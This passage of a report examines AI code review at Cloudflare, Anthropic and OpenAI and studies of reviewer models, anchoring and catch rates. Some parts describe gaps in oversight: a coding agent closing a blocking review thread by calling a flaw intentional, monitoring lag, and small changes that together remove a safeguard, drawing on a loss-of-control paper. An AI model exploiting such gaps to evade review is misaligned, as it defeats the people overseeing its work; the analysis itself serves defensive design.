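Cloudflare is also moving rules that a machine can check exactly into linters, which are ordinary programs that scan code for specific patterns in milliseconds. Another agent reviews technical designs before coding starts and leaves a link to its findings on the document. It had reviewed almost 600 designs since May. Reimann does not say the agent can halt the work, but he says Cloudflare plans to flag high-impact designs for extra human review.

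Nearly all the public evidence comes from Cloudflare, which sells several of the products the system runs on. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Turns Engineering Standards into an AI-Enforced Control System* (2026) summarizes the update but isn't an independent test of it.

Cloudflare claimed in May 2026 that its AI reviewers would have rejected the changes that caused two global outages in November and December 2025 if it had enforced its new rules earlier. One of the rules prohibits a shortcut in the Rust programming language that crashes a program when an operation fails, as happened in November. Such a rule is easy to write after the outage, and a linter could enforce it without AI. A fairer test would be to see whether the reviewers block both original changes without the new rules.

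## Anthropic and OpenAI: AI review of code their own models write

On Anthropic's Claude Code team, Claude writes about 90 percent of the code and also reviews it. Wang, Osmani and Lunt (2026) describe the process in *How the Claude Code team does code review*. The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author, as long as reverts and incidents don't increase. It tracks how many human approvals and comments each pull request gets and how long it waits for a person. The team takes a rise in reverts or incidents to mean that it has only moved human work from reviewing to repairing.

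From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40 percent. These are Anthropic's own figures, and they compare one team at two dates, so the drop could be due to improvements in the model that writes the code as easily as to better review. The number of reverts may not have fallen. For example, if merges exactly doubled and the reverted share fell by 40 percent, the team would be reverting 20 percent more changes than before. The team can also switch off a faulty feature without reverting the code, which keeps some mistakes out of the count.

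### From the author's laptop to the users

If the online shop used this process, Sam's agent would write the expiring reset link, then run the tests and show the output. A second agent that hadn't seen the conversation would review the changed lines before the first agent opened a pull request. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code and has an interest in its success, estimates that giving Claude a way to check its own work makes the result two to three times better, according to @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」*, a Japanese summary of the post.

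Once the pull request is open, automated tests run on every platform, and a failure blocks the merge. Several Claude agents also look for bugs in parallel, checking the change against the rest of the code and the purpose stated in the pull request. Other agents vote on each finding, and only findings with enough votes become comments. Each comment is labeled "Important", "Nit" (a minor fault) or "Pre-existing" (a bug that predates the change). A separate AI review covers security.

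An open finding from either review blocks the merge until someone fixes the problem or closes the thread with a reason. This is stricter than Cloudflare's system, which approves a change if its only finding is a single warning. But the block's effectiveness depends on who is allowed to close a thread. If Sam's agent is allowed to, it could lift the block on the line that logs every reset link by writing that the logging is intentional.

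The change then joins a merge queue, which repeats all the checks on the latest shared code with the change applied. This catches changes that pass alone but break the product together. New features usually start behind a flag, a setting that turns code on or off without a new release. Anthropic's employees use these features before customers do. The author and an on-call engineer watch for problems and can turn off the flag or undo the change. After an incident, the team asks which of these layers should have caught the fault.

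### Changes that merge without a second person

| Risk | Examples | Human approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, internal features, additions behind a flag | None, if the automated reviews pass |
| Medium | Ordinary product changes, and sensitive areas such as caching, the automatic updater and system prompts | One |
| High | The riskiest code, and a few cases that always need two people | Two |

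A classifier reads each change and sets its risk level. A second classifier can still require human review when the risk level doesn't, and changes to some files always require it. Classifiers that read the code are more likely to recognize a security limit, such as the shop's thirty-minute limit, than Cloudflare's rules on length and file path. But their mistakes are harder to predict, and a change wrongly rated low-risk skips review by a colleague who might have noticed the fault.

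Under these rules, an agent's approval never counts as a person's (paddo, 2026, *Claude Reviewing Claude*). That avoids the confusion at Bashi AI, but the one person involved may still have done very little. By July 2026, 65 percent of the team's product-engineering pull requests came through Claude Tag, which takes requests in the chat program Slack (Willison, 2026, *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*), so the human author of such a change may only have typed a sentence into a chat.

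The team doesn't yet have a circuit breaker, a mechanism that would require more human approvals as soon as reverts or incidents rose. Its engineers want one before they let more changes merge without human approval, @IT reports. For now, someone has to notice the rise on a dashboard and tighten the rules by hand, and that person may be under pressure to keep shipping.

Anthropic has also relaxed an approval that comes before coding. Its security team used to review the design of each new project. In an article on securing its own software development, Anthropic says teams can now approve their own projects if Claude rates the launch as low-risk, because an agent can build a prototype in hours and a design fault no longer takes months to fix. That argument is sound for prototypes but weaker for faults that reach customers, because the damage doesn't depend on how quickly someone wrote the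 code.

### Fifty rounds of review in one night

To test its reviewer, the team collected pull requests that had caused incidents or needed reverting. Engineers who knew the code confirmed each bug and where it was. The reviewer runs on this collection every day, and the team measures the effect of any change to the reviewer's prompts, tools or model. The collection is a good test because it uses real faults that got past earlier checks, but it can't include faults that nobody has noticed yet.

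The team also sorts the reviewer's comments by how people responded, such as by fixing the problem, calling the comment wrong or saying the behavior was intended. When the same complaint recurs, the team tries to prevent it with an automatic code check or a clearer instruction to the coding agents.

False alarms and trivial comments cause more trouble when the author is an agent, because an agent acts on every one and each fix triggers another review. One pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review and repair in one night. The team found that about 59 percent of the code the reviewer kept flagging had been there since the first review. The reviewer had been finding old bugs a few at a time, so the agent's fixes caused only part of the loop.

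According to paddo, the team changed the rules for repeat reviews, and the reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink. The share of internal pull requests that passed after one round rose from 65 to 78 percent. The share needing five or more rounds fell from 8.9 to 1.5 percent, and the average number of reviews before passing fell from 2.08 to 1.32. A limit on rounds produces some of this improvement by itself, and a reviewer that reported fewer bugs would also need fewer rounds. The team says it also tracks the share of known bugs the reviewer finds and puts catching bugs first, which is the right safeguard.

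### Code Review and Claude Ship

Anthropic began selling a version of this reviewer in March 2026. Its announcement, *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, says the product won't approve pull requests because "that's still a human call". The product's documentation, *Code Review*, says its findings don't block a merge either. Customers therefore got a reviewer with less authority than the one in the Claude Code team's own repository.

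A review by Anthropic's AI reviewer took about 20 minutes and cost $15 to $25, according to ITPro's *Anthropic says ‘code review has become a bottleneck’*. At Cloudflare, a review took under four minutes and cost $1.19. Anthropic says the share of its pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16 to 54 percent, presumably because the AI's comments count. The reviewer found problems in 84 percent of changes over 1,000 lines and 31 percent of those under 50 lines.

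Anthropic also says its engineers marked less than one percent of findings as incorrect. This figure probably understates the false alarms, because it leaves out any wrong comments that engineers ignored without marking.

Anthropic introduced Claude Ship on 23 November 2026. It combines Code Review with two new agents, which are still in beta. PR Steward fixes failed tests, merge conflicts and problems reviewers raise, then leaves a comment explaining what it changed and how to undo it. Claude Approvals approves changes allowed under a policy that the team writes in plain language. Developers can use a new command, /ship, to have Claude open the pull request, review it and make the fixes.

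| Tool | Can it block a merge? | Can it approve? | Who can merge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Review, as documented in June | No | No | The customer's team |
| PR Steward | No | No | The customer's team |
| Claude Approvals | Yes, if the team makes its approval mandatory | Yes, where the policy allows | A person, or GitHub automatically |
| The /ship command | No | No | Depends on the developer's permissions and the repository's rules |

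The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026) reports that a change can reach the shared code without human involvement if the policy allows it and GitHub's automatic merging is on. Anthropic warns that the service "may miss bugs, security vulnerabilities, or other issues", as quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*. It advises most customers to start in observe-only mode, which lets a team compare Claude's decisions with its own before Claude's take effect. This is also the easiest way to estimate a false-alarm rate, and Cloudflare's new standards start as recommendations for a similar reason.

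Claude Approvals becomes active only when the policy file is on the repository's default branch, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026). If Claude also reads the rules from that branch, an author can't loosen the policy in the same pull request that Claude is reviewing. Someone could still propose a looser policy in an earlier pull request, so a team should require a person's approval for any change to the file, which a GitHub rule can enforce. In *AI in the PR review loop*, Anthropic tells teams that use its reviewer to require approval from a code owner, the person responsible for the affected files.

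### OpenAI's case for fewer comments

OpenAI's account of its own code reviewer is older, from December 2025, and covers models in the GPT-5 family. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) argue that a reviewer should favor precision (the share of its comments that are correct) over recall (the share of real bugs it finds), because developers stop using a slow or noisy reviewer, and an unused reviewer catches no bugs. The team therefore accepted a modest loss of recall.

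A comment is worth making, on their reasoning, if its expected benefit is greater than its expected cost:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm > 0

Suppose a developer takes ten minutes to check a comment, and a false alarm wastes another twenty minutes by interrupting their work. A comment about a misspelling in a research notebook is 90 percent likely to be right but saves five minutes if it is. Its expected value is 4.5 − 10 − 2, a loss of 7.5 minutes. A comment about the line that logs the shop's reset links might save two working days, or 960 minutes. Even with a 10 percent chance of being right, its expected value is 96 − 10 − 18, a gain of 68 minutes.

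So the formula favors leaving out trivial faults but reporting severe ones, even when the reviewer is unsure about them. The general preference for precision depends on the claim that each false alarm reduces developers' trust and makes them less likely to read the next comment. That claim is plausible, and the Claude Code team's experience with fifty rounds adds a second reason to prefer precision. OpenAI lets teams adjust the balance through written instructions, which a payments team probably should do.

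OpenAI wants the opposite balance when it trains a model to write code. Automated checks grade the model's attempts, and false alarms are acceptable because no developer has to read them. The checks can also use information about the task that a reviewer in daily use has to guess. Trębacz and colleagues warn that using one checker for both training and daily review could make it worse at both.

### Access to the whole repository

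OpenAI's first well-known attempt at AI code review was CriticGPT, a June 2024 model that pointed out errors in ChatGPT's code. Trębacz and colleagues say it influenced their methods but was designed for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for everyday use. Their newer reviewer reasons before answering, can search the whole repository and run code, and has targets for speed and precision.

Earlier AI reviewers usually saw only the changed lines. In the shop's pull request, those lines might correctly reject expired links on the website. The reviewer would need the rest of the repository to see that the mobile app checks links in a different file, and would need to run the code to confirm that the app still accepts expired links.

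OpenAI found that GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it had this access, and that training the model specifically for review improved it further. With only the changed lines and a default prompt, GPT-5 made many valuable comments but also many false ones. People judged the comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. This is a reasonable way to measure precision but a weaker way to measure recall, because a bug that no version of the reviewer mentioned wouldn't appear in the results.

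Inside OpenAI, the AI reviews every pull request, and OpenAI reports that authors change their code after 52.7 percent of its comments. A code change is better evidence than silence that a comment was useful, though it isn't proof. OpenAI also reports that more than 80 percent of reactions to the comments are positive and that fewer merged changes later need a bug fix, but it gives no figure for the drop in bug fixes. The post describes the AI commenting on code, not approving it, and calls the reviewer a support tool that doesn't replace careful judgment.

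The reviewer and the coding agent use the same underlying model, so OpenAI checked whether the reviewer is more lenient toward code from that model. The reviewer commented on 36 percent of pull requests written entirely by Codex. Of those comments, 46 percent led to a change, compared with 53 percent of comments on human-written code. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer is similarly effective on both. That is a generous reading, since their other test also showed that the reviewer found more known bugs in human-written code than in Codex's.

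### Why checking can need less computation than writing

Trębacz and colleagues argue that finding a fault usually takes less computation than writing a correct change. A coding agent that builds the expiring link has to find every part of the program that handles links, choose where to store the time and produce a version that works, while a reviewer can show that the result is wrong with one example, such as a link that still works after thirty-one minutes.

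They tested this by giving the newer reviewer different amounts of computation and counting how many faults it found from a set that an earlier AI reviewer had reported and people had confirmed. It found a large share of the severe faults using a small fraction of the tokens needed to write the code. Extra computation mostly reduced false alarms. On code that Codex wrote, however, the reviewer's performance fell faster as they reduced its computation.

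The test favors the reviewer because an AI had already found every fault in the set, so faults that AI reviewers tend to miss weren't included. The argument also applies more to rejecting a change than to approving one. A reviewer can reject the shop's feature after one failed test, but to approve it, the reviewer has to be reasonably sure that nothing fails, which could take as much work as writing the feature. A team that lets an AI approve changes shouldn't assume that a review that takes little work is enough.

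### AI screens first and people audit a few cases

Both companies monitor their agents' actions as well as reviewing their code. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) uses public documents to model this monitoring at a generic AI laboratory. In that model, automated monitors flag suspicious activity, further filters narrow down and summarize what was flagged, and people examine a minority of cases in depth. If the first monitor misses something, no one at a later stage is likely to see it.

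One assumption of the model is that a person ordinarily reviews an agent's code before it enters the shared code. The Claude Code team's low-risk tier is already an exception. Published accounts also exclude some categories of code from coverage, and Carlucci and colleagues question whether human reviewers have enough time for the volume of changes. Reviewers also judge changes one at a time, so they can miss a series of changes that are each harmless but together remove a safeguard.

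Monitoring can also lag by 30 minutes, according to the public record, and an agent that acts every ten seconds takes 180 actions in that time. Similarly, the longer an agent runs between approval checkpoints, the more actions it takes before a person reviews them, and some may be hard to undo by then.

Carlucci and colleagues found a named role with the power to expand an AI system's deployment but no matching role with the power to restrict it. The Claude Code team has a similar problem on a smaller scale. Owners can let more low-risk changes merge without human approval, but nothing automatically reverses that decision when results get worse. Carlucci and colleagues analyzed published rules, so a laboratory may have internal arrangements that close some of these gaps.

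### Should people stop reading code?

Monperrus goes further than either company. He argues that agents can now serve every purpose of code review, including passing knowledge between colleagues, at a lower cost than people. He cites research at Microsoft that found human reviews poor at catching deep bugs, and says that a person faced with hundreds of plausible lines of code approves them because they look right and the tests pass. He would instead show that person a summary of what the agents agreed on.

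Human review is weak, which is consistent with the growing share of silent approvals at the company that doubled its output, but this doesn't show that agents review better. Much of Monperrus's evidence comes from benchmarks in which agents fix reported bugs, which test writing code rather than reviewing it, although he also cites studies that rated AI comments about as highly as those of trained reviewers. He calls agent reviews deterministic, meaning the same code always gets the same result. The pull request with more than fifty rounds contradicts this, because the reviewer kept finding bugs in code it had already read.

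In *Agentic Code Review*, published four months before he co-wrote the Claude Code team's account, Osmani (2026) agrees that people can no longer read every line. He wants them to keep the decisions that a model can't take over and to remain accountable for the code, because a company can't expect a model to answer for an outage. The Claude Code team's rule is "You land it, you own it", so the person who merges a change normally fixes it if it breaks. This assigns responsibility, but an owner who never read the code may take longer to fix it.

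Another is judging whether the change is the right one to build. A model reviewing code rarely notices a requirement that nobody wrote down, such as when the shop's thirty minutes should begin. Osmani says agents make this harder because they usually discard their reasoning once they finish the code. He suggests attaching a short record of what the agent was trying to do and which options it rejected.

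The two sides differ most over shared understanding. No member of the Claude Code team has a complete mental model of the product, and the team says nobody needs one (InfoQ, *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code*, 2026). When engineers need to understand part of the code, they ask Claude for an explanation, which takes a few minutes and reflects the current version. Monperrus proposes much the same approach. It works for questions about what the code does, but less well for questions about why the team wanted it that way, unless somebody recorded the reason.

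How much this matters depends on the project. Osmani describes Kun Chen, a solo developer who merges about 40 pull requests a day and has largely stopped reviewing code. Chen writes detailed plans before his agents start, so a person has thought about the purpose of each change before the code exists. An automated check then examines the agents' work before it merges. Osmani thinks this is reasonable for Chen but warns against copying it on a large team with an old codebase and many users, where a mistake can hurt people who had no part in the plan.

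## When the reviewer rewrites the answer: stronger and weaker models compared

Zuodong Xiang, a researcher quoted in LeadDev's *Your AI-coding agents might need an org chart* (2026), says, "You always want a more capable model to review your work." He compares it to having a senior engineer check a junior colleague's code. AI-DLC's default settings break this rule by giving reviewers a cheaper model than the one that usually writes the design.

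In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a single pair of models. They found that review by the stronger model improved programs written by the weaker one, but no combination of author and reviewer beat the stronger model working alone. Perhaps the stronger model should have done the work itself. Zhang and Shrestha (2026) tested this with many more models in *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*.

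### Forty-eight pairs in both directions

Zhang and Shrestha formed 48 pairs from 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models range in size from 3 to 72 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. They tested each pair twice, once with the stronger model as reviewer and once with the weaker, which gives 96 review directions. Twelve pairs worked on each of four kinds of task: 2,500 math problems, 2,500 multiple-choice knowledge questions, 832 Python programming tasks and 901 reasoning questions. Programs graded all the answers, without a language model as judge.

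Both models first answered each question alone. The reviewer then read the question and the author model's full response. It was told in its prompt that the response might be right or wrong, and instructed to keep a correct answer and fix an incorrect one. Either way, the reviewer wrote out a complete solution, which counted as the final answer. This reviewer can only repeat or replace the author's answer, and can't stop the work or send it back.

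### The gain over the author and the gain over the stronger model

Studies of AI review usually report the gain over the author model, which is the accuracy of the final answers minus the author model's accuracy alone. Zhang and Shrestha also report the gain over the stronger model, which is the accuracy of the final answers minus that of whichever model is more accurate alone. If this gain is negative, using the stronger model without review would have been more accurate. The capability gap is the stronger model's accuracy minus the weaker model's when each works alone.

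When the stronger model reviews, the author is the weaker model, so the three numbers are linked:

gain over the author = capability gap + gain over the stronger model

In math, Llama-3.1-8B solved 40.9 percent of the problems alone and Qwen3-8B solved 80.6 percent, a gap of 39.6 percentage points when calculated from unrounded figures. When Qwen3-8B reviewed Llama's answers, the final answers were 33.2 points more accurate than Llama's alone but 6.4 points less accurate than Qwen3-8B's alone. Reporting only the 33.2-point gain would hide the fact that a team with access to Qwen3-8B would have got more right answers by using it alone.

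When the weaker model reviews, the author is already the stronger model, so the two gains are the same number.

Zhang and Shrestha use "capability transfer" for cases where a stronger reviewer supplies answers it could have given by itself, and reserve "verification" for accuracy beyond what either model reaches alone. They classify by outcome, so a reviewer that could solve the problem alone counts as transferring capability even if it reached the right answer by carefully checking the author's work. The distinction helps in deciding whether to pay for a review, but it doesn't show how the reviewer worked.

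### Nine directions out of 96

| Final answers compared with each model alone | Stronger model reviews | Weaker model reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Worse than the author | 1 | 22 |
| No clear difference from the author | 5 | 18 |
| Better than the author, worse than the stronger model | 22 | Not possible |
| Better than the author, level with the stronger model | 19 | Not possible |
| Better than the stronger model | 1 | 8 |

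A direction counts as better or worse only if the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference excludes zero. If review made no difference, we would still expect two or three wins by chance across 96 such intervals, so some of the nine wins may be due to chance.

Stronger reviewers nearly always improved on the author's answers, by 7.6 points on average, but their final answers were 3.1 points less accurate than the answers they gave working alone. For every extra 10 points of accuracy gap between the two models, the gain over the author rose by 8.2 points and the gain over the stronger model alone fell by 1.8, so reviewing became a worse use of the stronger model even as it appeared to help more.

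Weaker reviewers lowered the author's accuracy by 1.6 points on average. Significant drops were much more common when the gap between the two models was wide, occurring in 10 of the 13 directions with a gap of at least 14 points and 12 of the other 35. Seven of the eight improvements by weaker reviewers came from pairs no more than 7 points apart. But among the 26 directions with a gap under 8 points, as many got significantly worse as got better.

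These results support the practitioners' rule only if the author is already fixed. A team stuck with a weak author gains a lot from a stronger reviewer and risks losing accuracy with a weaker one. If the team can choose which model writes, the rule is poor advice. For the same two models, the final answers were on average 1.5 points more accurate when the stronger one wrote and the weaker one reviewed than with the roles reversed. The stronger model with no reviewer did better than either arrangement.

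### Programming tasks

Review did worst on code. Stronger reviewers raised the author's accuracy by only 2.7 points, leaving it 3.5 points below what the reviewers achieved alone. Weaker reviewers lowered it by 4.0 points. The drop was significant in eight of 12 directions, and no direction improved significantly. In the worst case, review by Llama-3.2-3B reduced the share of Qwen3-8B's programs that worked by 12 points, from about 42 to 30 percent.

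The averages combine repairs and damage, which the next table separates. All figures are per 100 programming tasks.

| What the review changed | Stronger model reviews | Weaker model reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Only the reviewer could solve the task alone, and the final program works | +4.0 | +1.1 |
| Neither could solve it alone, and the final program works | +2.4 | +1.4 |
| Only the author could solve it alone, and the final program fails | −1.4 | −3.4 |
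| Both could solve it alone, and the final program fails | −2.3 | −3.1 |
| Net change from the author alone | +2.7 | −4.0 |

The last kind of damage is the most avoidable. The review ended with a failing program even though the author had already written a working one and the reviewer could write one too. The stronger reviewer also missed most of its chances to fix the author's failures. In about 14 of every 100 tasks, it could write a working program where the author had failed, but it delivered one in only four of those 14.

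Code may have come out worse because a reviewer has to reproduce a whole program, and any small edit can break it. To confirm a multiple-choice answer, the reviewer only has to repeat a letter. The coding tasks were also hard for these models, the best of which solved fewer than 44 percent alone, and neither author nor reviewer could run the code.

### Anchoring on the author's answer

Reviewers lost so many right answers mainly because of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an answer one has already seen. One math problem was to count the natural numbers below 1,000 that have exactly three divisors. Only squares of primes qualify (4, for example, has the divisors 1, 2 and 4), so the answer is the number of primes whose square is below 1,000. There are 11, the largest being 31, whose square is 961.

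Llama-3.1-8B listed the primes only up to 29 and answered 10. Working alone, Qwen3-8B included 31 and answered 11. As a reviewer, Qwen3-8B correctly wrote that it needed the primes up to 31, then copied a list that stopped at 29 and answered 10.

Zhang and Shrestha found that when the author was wrong and the reviewer, working alone, had been right, the final answer after review was right only 40 percent of the time with the stronger model as reviewer and 17 percent with the weaker one. In most of the remaining cases, the final answer was the author's wrong answer. When only the author had been right, the final answer stayed right 76 percent of the time with a stronger reviewer and 85 percent with a weaker one.

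Looking at a problem a second time might by itself make a model drop right answers. To test this, Zhang and Shrestha gave some reviewers their own earlier answers to review, with the same prompt. On math and knowledge questions that only the reviewer had answered correctly, the reviewers kept 916 of 961 right answers when they reviewed their own answers and 524 when they reviewed the other model's, so nearly all of the loss came from seeing the other model's answer.

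The instruction to keep a correct answer wasn't the cause either. Zhang and Shrestha replaced it with a prompt that told the reviewer to solve the problem and state its own answer before reading the author's. In four directions, reviewers then kept 55 percent of these right answers, compared with 61 percent under the original prompt. The author's solution was already in the reviewer's input, so it could still influence the reviewer's own answer. In math, reviewers also often skipped stating an answer first. A team that wants an independent answer should therefore withhold the author's work until the reviewer has given one.

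### Equal alone, 51 answers apart as reviewers

When two models are close in capability, the gap between them predicts the result poorly. Bui and Mai (2026), in *Who Should Verify?*, compared two reviewers that, working alone, each answered 803 of the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions correctly. Both reviewed answers by a third model, Haiku-5-5, which got about 786 right. As in Zhang and Shrestha's experiments, the reviewer's answer became the final one.

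| Reviewer | Right alone | Author's errors corrected | Author's right answers spoiled | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku-4-5 | 803 | 98 | 122 | 762 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 803 | 93 | 66 | 813 |

The two reviewers corrected nearly the same number of errors, so almost all of the difference between their results came from how many right answers they changed to wrong ones. Zhang and Shrestha found the same pattern when a weaker model reviewed a slightly stronger one. Successful and harmful reviewers were about equally likely to contribute their own right answers, but the successful ones kept 92 percent of the answers that only the author model had right, compared with 72 percent for the harmful ones.

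A team should choose a reviewer by testing candidates on work whose faults it already knows, counting the errors they fix and the errors they introduce separately, rather than by public benchmark scores. When Bui and Mai chose reviewers by the accuracy of the final answers instead of each reviewer's standalone accuracy, results on new questions were 2.9 points better on average across four author models. Part of that gain came from skipping the review when the author model did better without it. They drew their questions from a set that many models got wrong, which makes disagreement more likely, so the difference may be smaller on ordinary work. The selection method made no difference in a second test, where three versions of one small model checked numerical reports.

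### Choosing between two independent answers

A second model could still be useful because it makes different mistakes. In Zhang and Shrestha's pairs, at least one model was right on 7.5 percent more of the questions than the stronger model alone. Anchoring during review eliminated most of that advantage.

Their alternative is a selector, which lets both models answer separately and then picks one of the answers. The selector is a small statistical program that uses signs such as each model's confidence in its wording, the length of each answer and whether the two answers agree. It doesn't call a language model again.

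| Method | Accuracy compared with the stronger model alone | Cost compared with the stronger model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger model reviews | −3.0 points | 2.8 times |
| Weaker model reviews | −1.6 points | 2.6 times |
| Selector | +1.2 points | 1.9 times |

The selector was not significantly less accurate than review in any pair. It was also cheaper, because a reviewer reads the author's whole answer as well as the question. Zhang and Shrestha measured cost as the model's size multiplied by the number of tokens it reads and writes. Providers usually charge more for written tokens, and when they gave written tokens four times the weight of read ones, the selector was only 2 to 11 percent cheaper than review.

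A gain of 1.2 points is modest for nearly double the cost, and many teams would reasonably use the stronger model alone. On code the gain was only half a point, which could be chance. The selector also has to learn from questions with known answers, about 1,000 per pair in math and knowledge. A simpler rule, choosing the answer whose wording the model was more confident in, needs no such questions but scored 3.7 points lower than the stronger model alone.

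Showing the reviewer both answers side by side didn't work as well, even though it took a third model call. The reviewer went back to many of its own correct answers, but also to many of its wrong ones.

In software, choosing between independent answers means building the feature twice. The online shop could have two agents write the expiring reset link separately and keep the version that passes more tests. That would protect the shop from a mistake only one agent made, but not from one both made.

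### Differences from a reviewer that halts the work

Most of the damage in these experiments was possible only because the reviewer could rewrite the answer. A reviewer that can only block the shop's pull request can't replace a working program with a broken one. If it wrongly objects, the immediate effect is a delay, although the author may still break the program while trying to satisfy the objection. AI-DLC's use of a weaker reviewer is therefore less risky than the 22 significantly worse results suggest.

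Zhang and Shrestha also scored only the final answer, so a reviewer that noticed a mistake but replaced it with another got no credit. A reviewer that halts the work instead of rewriting the answer would have caught the first mistake.

If the author model has to repair a fault the reviewer finds, its own ability limits the result. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer (2026) tested this arrangement in a small pilot on 100 math problems. A mid-tier reviewer raised the author's accuracy by 12 points without making any correct answer wrong. The weakest reviewer changed no final answers, so it wasted money but did no harm.

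Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, likewise lets only one agent write while others advise it. *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) reports that this worked when both models were strong, but that letting a weaker coding model consult a stronger one didn't work well, because the weaker model was poor at judging when to ask and what to ask. This is a vendor's account without detailed measurements, but it suggests that a more capable adviser can't fully make up for a weak coding model.

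Anchoring probably does affect reviewers that only give a verdict, because a reviewer that follows the author's reasoning will approve the author's mistake. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-4.1 sorted 219 items into categories. Its accuracy fell from 76 to 68 percent when its input included a wrong earlier label and related details. A warning reduced the estimated loss to zero, though the sample was too small to rule out a loss of a few points. This is another reason to keep the author's claims out of a reviewer's prompt, which the orchestrator in Abdo and Brom's workflow often failed to do.

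Zhang and Shrestha's reviewers also couldn't run code, whereas OpenAI's reviewer can. Access to tests might weaken anchoring, because a failed test is evidence that doesn't depend on the author's explanation, but Zhang and Shrestha didn't try this.

Finally, the models were much smaller than those companies use for code review, and they mostly answered without extended reasoning, which means working through a problem at length before responding. Zhang and Shrestha tested Qwen3-8B with extended reasoning on 500 math problems. When it reviewed the weaker Llama-3.1-8B, it kept 93 percent of the right answers that it alone had found, up from 77 percent without extended reasoning. When it reviewed the stronger Qwen3-32B, it still gave up about a third of such answers, mostly for Qwen3-32B's wrong answer. In both cases, the final answers were about 3 percentage points less accurate than Qwen3-8B's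 own.

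## When the reviewer can only accept or reject

A reviewer that can only accept or reject a change can't spoil working code by rewriting it, so its value depends mainly on its catch rate and its false-alarm rate. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured both rates for three Claude 5.5 models reviewing code changes that looked finished but were often wrong.

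### Ninety patches that had passed their tests

The patches came from public submissions by many coding agents. Each tried to fix a real issue in Django, a framework for building websites in Python, and each passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. Patches that failed a stricter set of tests, SWE-ABS, were labeled wrong, and the rest were labeled correct. After the reviews, Shen and colleagues rechecked every label against written rules and changed 11, which left 55 wrong patches and 35 correct ones.

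Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, listed from most to least expensive, each reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort. The effort setting influences how much a model thinks, writes and uses its tools before it answers. Each reviewer received the issue, the Django code and the patch, and had no internet access. It could read files, run commands and write its own tests, but it couldn't see the benchmark's tests or the official fix. Its instructions were to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered.

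| Reviewer | Effort | Wrong patches rejected (catch rate) | Correct patches rejected (false-alarm rate) | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | Low | 18 of 55 (33%) | 2 of 35 (6%) | 4.4 cents |
| Opus 5.5 | Medium | 29 (53%) | 2 (6%) | 9.5 cents |
| Opus 5.5 | High | 30 (55%) | 2 (6%) | 12.0 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 19 (35%) | 2 (6%) | 2.3 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Medium | 22 (40%) | 3 (9%) | 2.7 cents |
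| Sonnet 5.5 | High | 28 (51%) | 3 (9%) | 4.7 cents |
| Haiku 5.5 | Low | 12 (22%) | 2 (6%) | 0.2 cents |
| Haiku 5.5 | Medium | 20 (36%) | 7 (20%) | 0.4 cents |
| Haiku 5.5 | High | 27 (49%) | 4 (11%) | 0.8 cents |

These figures count 15 unusable verdicts from Sonnet and Haiku as rejections. Even the best setting accepted 45 percent of the wrong patches, so none of these reviewers reliably blocks wrong patches by itself.

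Haiku at high effort rejected 27 wrong patches, close to the 29 that Opus rejected at medium effort, for about 8 percent of the cost. Both rejected 22 of the same wrong patches. But Haiku also rejected more correct patches, and the sample is too small to show whether the two are equally good. Haiku at high effort also caught nine more wrong patches than Opus at low effort, for less than a fifth of the price. A team that uses cheaper reviewers, as AI-DLC does by default, should probably raise the reviewers' effort before paying for a larger model.

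The study doesn't show whether a reviewer has to be as capable as the author, because Shen and colleagues didn't compare the reviewers' coding ability with that of the agents that wrote the patches. They did find that knowing the right answer doesn't guarantee a good review. They asked Opus to write the official fixes from the issue text alone. In 38 of 67 cases, it reproduced every line of the fix that it couldn't have copied from the issue, presumably because it had seen the fixes in training. At medium effort, Opus accepted 64 percent of the wrong patches for issues whose fix it fully remembered and 27 percent for those whose fix it remembered in part. The fully remembered issues may have been harder to review, or Opus may have approved patches without checking them properly because they resembled the fix it remembered.

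Shen develops a tool that uses AI reviewers as a gate. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the analysis code and drafted the paper. The results are unfavorable to such gates, and most of the data are public. Only the Opus part followed a preregistered plan.

### Faults the reviewers noticed and accepted

The reviewers accepted wrong patches 290 times across the nine settings. In 111 of those reviews, the reviewer described the defect that made the patch wrong but didn't judge it serious enough to reject the patch. Haiku at high effort did this in 16 of its 28 wrong acceptances.

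That decision may often have been reasonable. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the issue may not have required the behavior that the strict test checked. Of the other 23 wrong patches, Opus at high effort caught 15 and Haiku at high effort caught 12. These counts are rough because language models judged what the issues required and what the reviews described, and no person checked their judgments.

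Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, found a similar gap between reporting a fault and blocking on it. Dong's AI auditors read short Python functions that had passed their visible tests, though some failed hidden ones. Over eight readings, the standard auditor blocked 30 percent of the defective functions, while a stronger model from the same company as the author model blocked only about 4 percent. When advisory findings are also counted, the stronger model flagged 59 percent and the standard auditor about 35 percent. The stronger model also flagged more correct code by that measure, and it ran with different sampling settings, so this isn't a clean test of skill. But the results do show that a catch rate partly measures how serious a fault has to be before the reviewer will block on it.

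### What a halting reviewer adds

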